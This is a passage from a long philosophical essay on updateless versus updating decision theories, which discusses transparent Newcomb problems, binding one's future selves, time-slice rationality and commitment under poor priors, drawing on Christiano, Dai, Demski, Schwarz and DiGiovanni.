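One commenter slightly disagreed, arguing that if your future selves follow EDT, they are probably similar enough to make win-win trades without being bound, because each would treat its own choice as evidence about what the others do. Win-win trades would then be only a small part of what you gain by binding yourself.

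An example from the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?* helps explain this. Someone is about to duplicate you. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the duplication, a selfish person would want that copy to choose the two units for the other, but the copy will keep the one unit for itself. The result is different if both copies choose.

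| | Each copy with a choice keeps | Each copy with a choice gives |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies choose | 1 unit each | 2 units each |
| Only one copy chooses | 1 for the chooser, 0 for the other | 0 for the chooser, 2 for the other |

Suppose both choose without seeing what the other does, and let r be the chance that they choose alike. A copy that follows EDT expects 2r units if it gives and 1 + 2(1 − r) if it keeps, so it gives whenever r is above 0.75. Exact copies in matching rooms should easily exceed that, and each ends up with two units without any binding. Copies that follow CDT keep their units and get one each, because neither can affect what the other does. They would therefore gain from binding themselves even in this case.

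If only one copy has a choice, correlation doesn't help, because the chooser's generosity isn't evidence that the other copy will give it anything. Giving would lose it one unit and get it nothing back. The person before the duplication still prefers giving, because they care about both copies equally and two units are better than one. But once the chooser knows its position, it will give only if its earlier self made a commitment or kept it from coming to care only about itself.

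The commenter listed one-way transfers like this among the main additional benefits of keeping your values fixed. The transfers go from selves who are well placed to help to selves who are well placed to be helped, and they predictably leave some selves worse off. How much to transfer depends on how you weigh one future self's gains against another's losses. The other main benefit was changing which future selves are likely to exist, though those selves may not care about that. The commenter suspected that even the transfers might really be changes in which selves exist, since almost anything you do now gives your future selves slightly different memories. The commenter still thought keeping your values fixed was "fine and good" overall.

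In the transparent game, binding costs the player $1,000 whatever they see. The player gains overall only because binding makes a full box, and therefore a self who sees one, much more likely. So it seems wrong to call binding a win-win trade between the selves who see the boxes, though the player who hasn't looked yet has good reason to want it.

### Cooperation between successive selves

Selves that exist one after another have a harder time cooperating than two copies choosing at once. LSE's *Negotiating with myself* (2016) compares the problem to an example that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. Two farmers need to harvest their crops at different times, and each would do better with the other's help. But once the first farmer's crop is in, that farmer has nothing more to gain this season by helping the second. People do strike similar deals with themselves, such as taking a coffee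 and TV break now in exchange for grading five more papers before dinner. The paper considers whether such deals can still help when temptation changes the person's preferences.

Unlike farmers, who can refuse to help each other next year, the midnight creatures cannot punish anyone by withholding future help, so Christiano turned to correlation and prediction.

Correlation could give each day's creature a reason to help the next. Suppose each can spend one unit of effort to leave the next day's creature something worth two units. If Tuesday's creature follows EDT and doesn't yet know what Monday's creature left, its own generosity is evidence that Monday's creature was generous too. The numbers are the same as for two copies choosing at once, so Tuesday's creature should help Wednesday's if creatures on successive days have a more than 75% chance of choosing alike. But once it finds out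 what Monday's creature left, it no longer has this reason to help.

Prediction has the same weakness. Monday's creature might prepare things for Tuesday's only if it expects Tuesday's creature to make some art in return. But if Tuesday's creature follows EDT and can already see the preparations, it can keep them and make no art, like a player who can see that the big box is full.

The commenter who raised this problem with Christiano suggested two ways around it. Tuesday's creature might not know whether Monday's had helped, or it might care enough about worlds that don't seem real, perhaps because it thinks it could be in a simulation. Christiano therefore conceded that such cooperation requires either UDT or doubt about whether one is imaginary.

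Uncertainty about being imagined can be enough reason for Tuesday's creature to repay Monday's, because it wants there to be joy, no matter who experiences it. Suppose Monday's preparations add two units of joy to the real Tuesday, and repaying Monday's creature costs one. If Tuesday's creature is only imagined by Monday's creature, deciding to repay leads Monday's creature to prepare, which adds the two units to the real world. If it is real, repaying costs one unit. Counting only the effects of its own act, it should repay if it thinks the chance that it is imaginary is above one in three. A creature that cared only about its own pleasure would not have this reason to repay, since the benefit would go to someone else.

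Christiano said readers who don't sympathise with UDT could skip the passage on cooperation, and that he should have moved it to an appendix or signposted it better. He included it because a supporter of UDT might call the creature unreasonable for working at cross-purposes with itself. His main argument, that the creature has no special reason on any given day to serve the goals it has on other days, doesn't depend on that passage.

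### Respect for later selves

Another commenter objected to locking in values at all. If Monday's and Tuesday's creatures are one agent, Monday's may do as it likes with its own future. But if they are distinct agents, as Christiano's account allows, locking in Monday's values looks a lot like brainwashing someone to agree with you. The commenter accepted that this can be narrowly beneficial, but only if you ignore the downside of living among agents who might do the same to you. Altruism usually means helping people get more of what they care about, and preventing them from getting birth control to save them from sin doesn't do that. The commenter thought that respecting others' preferences by default would help us cooperate with other people and with our other selves.

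A similar dispute had come up under one of Dai's posts on pre-rationality. One commenter argued that if people could easily bind their future selves and had no direct objection to doing so, it would be irrational to let those selves have different preferences. The reply was that a slave owner would also want to mould a slave to share the owner's preferences, and that we shouldn't treat our future selves as slaves.

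There were two main answers to this. One was that some compromise preferences should make both the current self and the future selves better off, so altruism towards future selves is no reason to leave them unbound. The two-copy example counts against this as a general claim, because if only one copy has a choice, it loses a unit when its earlier self has bound it to give. The other answer was that moulding a friend hurts him by the standards of what he already wants, while a future self doesn't exist yet and so has no present wishes to violate. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks the preferences of people who don't yet exist also count.

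Christiano generally agreed with the objection about brainwashing. He thought an agent whose preferences change should respect the values of its earlier and later selves, much as it would respect those of other agents, and that the similarity between the selves somewhat strengthens the case for doing so. He thought the issue was subtle for possible future selves, as it is for any future creatures whose existence depends on what we do.

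He leaned towards being generous about the kinds of value change that have happened over past millennia, partly because we could have been in the place of the people concerned, but he wanted to remain cautious about sufficiently novel kinds. Neither attitude changed his view of the transparent game, where he thought the player's current values already give reasonable weight to each possible future self.

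## Rival views: updateless choice as a rule of rationality, and rationality at a single time

Christiano thinks a selfish player who sees an empty big box and takes the $1,000 makes no mistake, because they have stopped caring about the versions of themselves who saw a full one. Many defenders of updateless choice think taking the $1,000 is irrational, whatever the player cares about. A third group agrees with Christiano that the player is rational, but doesn't think a change in preferences is needed to explain why.

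### The hitchhiker and the twin

Christiano wrote that once you see what is in the big box, you intuitively have no reason to leave the small one. One reader had the opposite intuition when considering Parfit's hitchhiker, a desert traveller who will be rescued only if the driver predicts that they will pay, say, $1,000 once in town. The reader felt that they should pay when standing at the cash machine, even though nobody could force them to, because they wanted to be the sort of agent who follows through on "handshakes" with people who can foresee what they will do.

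Followers of CDT and EDT keep the $1,000, since the rescue is already over, and a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert. Suppose staying alive is worth $1 million to you and the driver predicts your choice correctly with probability p. A policy of paying is then worth p × $999,000, and a policy of not paying is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Paying is the better policy even if the driver's predictions are only slightly better than a coin toss.

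The hitchhiker problem covers only half of Christiano's game, although the reader believed the two problems were identical. Standing at the cash machine is like seeing a full big box, but the story has no equivalent of seeing an empty one, because a traveller left behind has no choice to make. Someone could consistently pay the driver and take the $1,000 beside an empty box. Gratitude may also explain some of the intuition, since the driver saved the traveller's life and the predictor only filled a box.

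Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), a relative of UDT, gives a more general reason to leave the small box. A follower of FDT asks which output of their decision procedure would have the best results, counting the effects on anyone who predicts it. Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that, for such a player, what they can see in the box makes no difference. If the procedure's output were "take the small box", the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the big box empty.

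In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, one commenter suggested, much as Christiano had, that the disagreement between FDT and CDT was a difference in values. On this view, followers of FDT act as if they value all their copies equally, while followers of CDT act as if they value only the copy they find themselves to be. A defender of FDT disagreed entirely, arguing that values have to come from a utility function, not from a decision theory.

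The defender's example was a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. In Schwarz's version, a prisoner and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Neither cares about the other. A follower of CDT confesses because that shortens her sentence whatever her clone does, so both serve five years. A follower of FDT stays silent because she knows her clone is following the same procedure, so both serve one year.

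The first commenter replied that the twin case is a stronger one for FDT, but that the suggestion was about cases where one copy makes itself worse off to benefit others, as in the transparent game. This seems right. Each twin gains from the pattern of choice that FDT requires, while a player who leaves the small box when the other is empty gets nothing. The twin case also doesn't separate updateless agents from ones that update, since a follower of EDT stays silent too if she thinks her clone is more than 10/14 (about 71%) likely to choose as she does.

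Defenders of FDT often argue that its followers end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among players who see a full box, those who follow CDT leave with more money, and the same is true among those who see an empty one. Followers of FDT do better only if we also count their greater chance of seeing a full box. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but thinks that someone could just as easily build a world where followers of FDT do worse because they follow it.

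### Agents that would not rewrite themselves

Another argument for updateless choice is based on what agents would do if they could rewrite themselves. Before looking, a follower of EDT would want to become someone who leaves the small box, so by EDT's own standards they should stop following it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call such a theory "in some sense inconsistent". They ask when an AI that could change itself would keep its safety properties, and they sketch proofs that some followers of UDT would not want to change themselves.

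Their simplest proof concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning outcomes depend on what the agent does in each situation and not on how it comes to do it. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. In a fair world the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

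Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later self to trust. Realistic agents work out what to do as situations arise, and can then fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again, knowing this is the second try. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red again.

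They need stronger assumptions to rule out such traps. One is that the agent can tell how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

Even fairness is a substantial assumption. One commenter on Demski's related work pointed out that an early decision to rewrite oneself and a later decision to act may be evidence about different things. A person who programs an AI today to act in a certain way probably decides much as other evolved creatures would, while an AI that makes the decision itself a thousand years later probably decides much as other advanced AIs would. The person might then have a reason not to leave the decision to the AI, even if both follow the same decision theory.

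The proofs give conditions under which a follower of UDT would be content to remain one. They don't show that everyone should follow UDT. They also assume that the agent's utility function stays the same throughout, which excludes people like Paul. Demski and colleagues remark that one can think of UDT as maximising the total welfare of one's possible selves. That is close to Christiano's interpretation, and it gives a player who doesn't care about that total no reason to leave the $1,000.

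### Time-slice rationality

Time-slice rationality is the view that rationality constrains a person at each moment but does not require agreement between moments. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends it. He holds that what you rationally ought to do concerns only the decisions you can make now, so before you look into the boxes, "leave the small box after looking" isn't one of your options. You can decide now to leave it, but your later self will also have to decide whether to leave it.

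Anthony DiGiovanni uses this view to argue against UDT. Your earlier and later selves mostly share values, but they have different evidence, and no standpoint takes priority over both of theirs. For the later self, the earlier one is just another agent it might need to coordinate with. If their choices together produce a sure loss, neither self fully controlled the result, and the later one has no duty to prevent it by making itself worse off.

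DiGiovanni agrees that the earlier self should bind the later one to leave the small box if it can. Time-slice rationality supports this without UDT. But merely intending to leave the box doesn't bind the later self or oblige it to follow through, just as your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to obey it.

People seem to get their future selves to do unwelcome things, such as going to the gym. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday cases the later self usually has its own reason to go along. Once you have worked up the willpower to go to the gym, going home feels worse than exercising, and your conscience makes you reluctant to reveal a friend's secret. It is harder to imagine working yourself up to leave money in an open box and then feeling worse about taking it than about leaving it.

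A defender of UDT could say that the later self is choosing a policy, and that leaving the small box is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that this is true only given the probabilities of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes. The later self does know, so using the earlier probabilities assumes what the defender is trying to prove.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, expresses the opposing intuition by asking why, if you would gladly rig up a bomb in the desert to blow off your arm unless you pay, you wouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to a case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in town with the driver. The frail, harmless driver demands that she burn $5. She wants you to be alive, but you already are, so she has no reason to burn the money. The comparison is exact only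 if the driver rescued you because of a prediction about her, but it distinguishes wanting the rescue from having a reason to pay for it afterwards.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, gives past decisions a larger role. He argues that they have rational authority over what we do later, and that someone who acts on one is in rational control at the time rather than driven by some mechanism. If he is right, a decision can carry more weight than a wish without forcing us to act on it. This is most plausible when nothing relevant has changed since the decision. It is less plausible for a player who has looked into the boxes, because that player has learned exactly what makes the plan unattractive.

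DiGiovanni and Christiano agree that the earlier self should bind the later one if it can, and that the later self has no duty to obey. But DiGiovanni thinks the two selves share values and conflict because they have different evidence, while Christiano thinks they conflict because what the player cares about has changed. Christiano is also willing to use UDT, whereas DiGiovanni thinks the later self should act on what it now knows. The two views can still support the same act. If an altruist who sees an empty box still cares about worlds where it was full, leaving the $1,000 may be best by their present values, and such values don't obviously violate time-slice rationality.

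Time-slice rationality is easiest to accept for someone like the midnight creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that inconsistency over time may be inevitable for a person so fragmented that they have no lasting concerns. It says the puzzling cases are those where someone has lasting concerns but makes choices that serve those concerns badly. A player who wants money both before and after looking seems to be such a case, unless Christiano is right that after looking they want it for different people.

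### Whether the dispute is only about preferences or words

Christiano called the disagreement about updatelessness largely semantic in the 2019 interview, and the commenter who began the 2023 exchange said much the same. Wei Dai replied that the point about values was fair and that it explained why many people find UDT counterintuitive. He added that a follower of UDT can value some copies more than others, as long as observations never change the weights. This requirement makes UDT incompatible with indexical values.

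But Dai denied that this made the dispute mostly semantic. Humans do seem to have indexical values, and he said that how to handle them is a big open problem in decision theory. "Just use CDT" is not a satisfactory answer, because as soon as people with indexical values could modify themselves, they would have an incentive to stop using CDT and drop those values. He wasn't sure what else followed from this.

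Part of the dispute looks verbal. A player who is certain that the big box is empty will make the same choice as one who no longer cares what happens if it is full, because an outcome with zero probability or zero value adds nothing to expected utility.

Whether the transparent game counts against EDT depends on how we describe it. Meacham thinks a decision rule is better if its followers would choose it as their rule, but he makes an exception for people who expect their values to change. Someone who now values everyone's happiness but will later value only money wouldn't want to follow EDT for life, and Meacham doesn't count this against EDT. He does count the transparent game against it, because he assumes that the player's values stay the same. If Christiano is right that looking changes them, the game falls under Meacham's exception.

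Dai's problem remains on either description, though an incentive to rewrite oneself before looking is not a reason to leave the $1,000 afterwards.

Schwarz would keep CDT and change what agents care about. If the prisoner cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own, she stays silent while following CDT. A proud man who would rather face disgrace than submit to a blackmailer also resists without a new decision theory. Schwarz's improved agents would still take both boxes in the transparent game, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

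### Acting as if one had been bound

Suppose you never bound yourself to refuse blackmail but would have wanted to. In Schwarz's example, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay but can make mistakes, and nothing like this will happen again. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the threat has already been made and avoiding it is no longer "on the table". But he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

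In another post, Schwarz distinguishes plans that would be rational to choose from plans that would be rational to carry out at every step. For a follower of EDT, always leaving the small box is rational to choose as a plan but not rational to carry out at every step. Defenders of UDT think that under a correct theory, a plan that is rational to choose would also be rational to carry out, while defenders of time-slice rationality think the two may differ.

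Meacham describes a rule that would close this gap, which he calls cohesive decision theory. Under this rule, you should do whatever you would have bound yourself to do, had you been able to. For each complete strategy, you multiply the value of each outcome by its probability under that strategy, using your initial probabilities and values, and add up the results. You then do what the best strategy prescribes for your present situation. The rule doesn't require willpower or an earlier promise. It also provides an answer to the defence that standard theory leads people to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, because people who follow this rule avoid those disasters without binding.

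Meacham also offers a version that keeps the initial probabilities but uses your current values. In Christiano's example, the first version tells Tuesday's creature to go back to making art if Monday's would have bound it to do so, while the second allows it to pursue joy. In the transparent game, if the player has stopped caring about worlds with a full box, they should take the $1,000 under the second version. At p = 0.9, taking it when the box is empty is worth 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 by their new values, and leaving it is worth nothing. So even if the player acts as if they had been bound, the right choice in this game can depend on whether their values have changed.

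Cohesive decision theory also has awkward results. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, despite that belief. Meacham acknowledges this problem.

A more recent proposal is to treat UDT and FDT as theories of commitment, which study what we should force our future selves to do, and to leave rational choice to ordinary decision theory. On this view, you make one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. You then pay the driver because of the kind of person you have become, even though paying is irrational when the time comes. The proposal's author thinks this view is easier to accept than FDT and leads to the same choices, but doesn't consider it the deepest account.

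Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" before we had ruled out a more elegant account, on which we should do what is rational at all times. DiGiovanni has a more practical worry. He accepts that convincing yourself of updatelessness might be reasonable in advance, but suspects that people overestimate how far their intentions bind them. They could then give up the $1,000 without having had the benefit of a real commitment.

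A version of Will MacAskill's Bomb case shows how demanding the proposal is. You see a live bomb in the left box. If you take that box, you will burn to death, and if you take the right box, you will spend hours cleaning up glitter. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there if and only if they expected you to take the right box. If you would accept that tiny risk of death to avoid the cleaning, the best policy in advance is to take the left box, so a fully committed person still takes it after seeing the bomb, and dies.

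One reader proposed another ending, in which the player loses their nerve, takes the right box and spends a week picking up glitter. This ending is much more likely, because seeing a bomb is overwhelming evidence that the predictor didn't think the player's commitment would hold.

### Binding oneself on a poor prior

A follower of UDT keeps judging policies by its prior, the probabilities it started with, so mistakes in the prior can do lasting damage. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use whatever someone happened to believe first, and prefers the beliefs they ought to have had with no evidence. Demski and colleagues describe the prior of an agent with limited computing power as "terrible", because the agent's judgements can be almost anything until it has had time to think.

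A follower of UDT can still learn from evidence when the problem allows it. Demski and colleagues imagine a counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where you watch a few tosses before the one that counts. If that toss lands heads, a predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor rewards you according to how often you would pay across all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the tosses you saw and always pay.

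Abram Demski, one of the three authors, has argued elsewhere that a broad prior can still prevent learning. Suppose you once gave a 50% chance to ending up in a world run by lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. You end up on Earth instead, and a predictor offers you a counterfactual mugging. If the lizards' reward is large enough, UDT has you refuse, as an updating agent would, even though you know you aren't in the lizards' world. Demski initially claimed that a broad prior would probably have this effect, but conceded to a commenter that many such possibilities might cancel out.

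He also imagines a predictor who asks for $100 every week, forever, based on a single coin toss. Each payment looks as good as the first when judged by the original 50–50 odds, so a follower of UDT never stops paying. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

His response is a form of open-minded updatelessness. You still give weight to possibilities that your observations have ruled out, but you can revise your prior as you think of new possibilities or reconsider which prior to trust. You could limit the payments by treating the two outcomes of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose you start with $500 and the predictor will ask for $100 up to five times, paying $10,000 per agreed payment in the other outcome. If you maximise the product of your final wealth in the two outcomes, you pay twice, leaving $300 in one and $20,500 in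 the other. Paying a third time lowers the product slightly, from 6.15 million to 6.1 million. Demski admits that this is only a toy analysis, since the party representing the outcome in which you pay gets nothing in return and so has no reason to bargain.

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on a version of UDT for agents with limited computing power, doubts that there is a general rule for deciding which information to ignore. Updating lets you correct mistakes, but you can lose the benefits of a fixed policy. In the game of Chicken, each player can be aggressive or back down, and both suffer badly if neither backs down. If you wait to see what your rival does and then respond sensibly, a rival who knows this will be aggressive and win. If you commit to aggression before learning anything about your rival, you may scare them off, but they may have made the same commitment for the same reason.

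Soto sees many partially updateless policies between updating on everything and updating on nothing. A few commitments look clearly good and a few clearly bad, but for most it is unclear whether to commit now or think longer, and thinking longer may reveal something you would rather not have known. He warns that someone who thinks about the problem for three seconds and then commits to aggression doesn't yet know what they have failed to consider.
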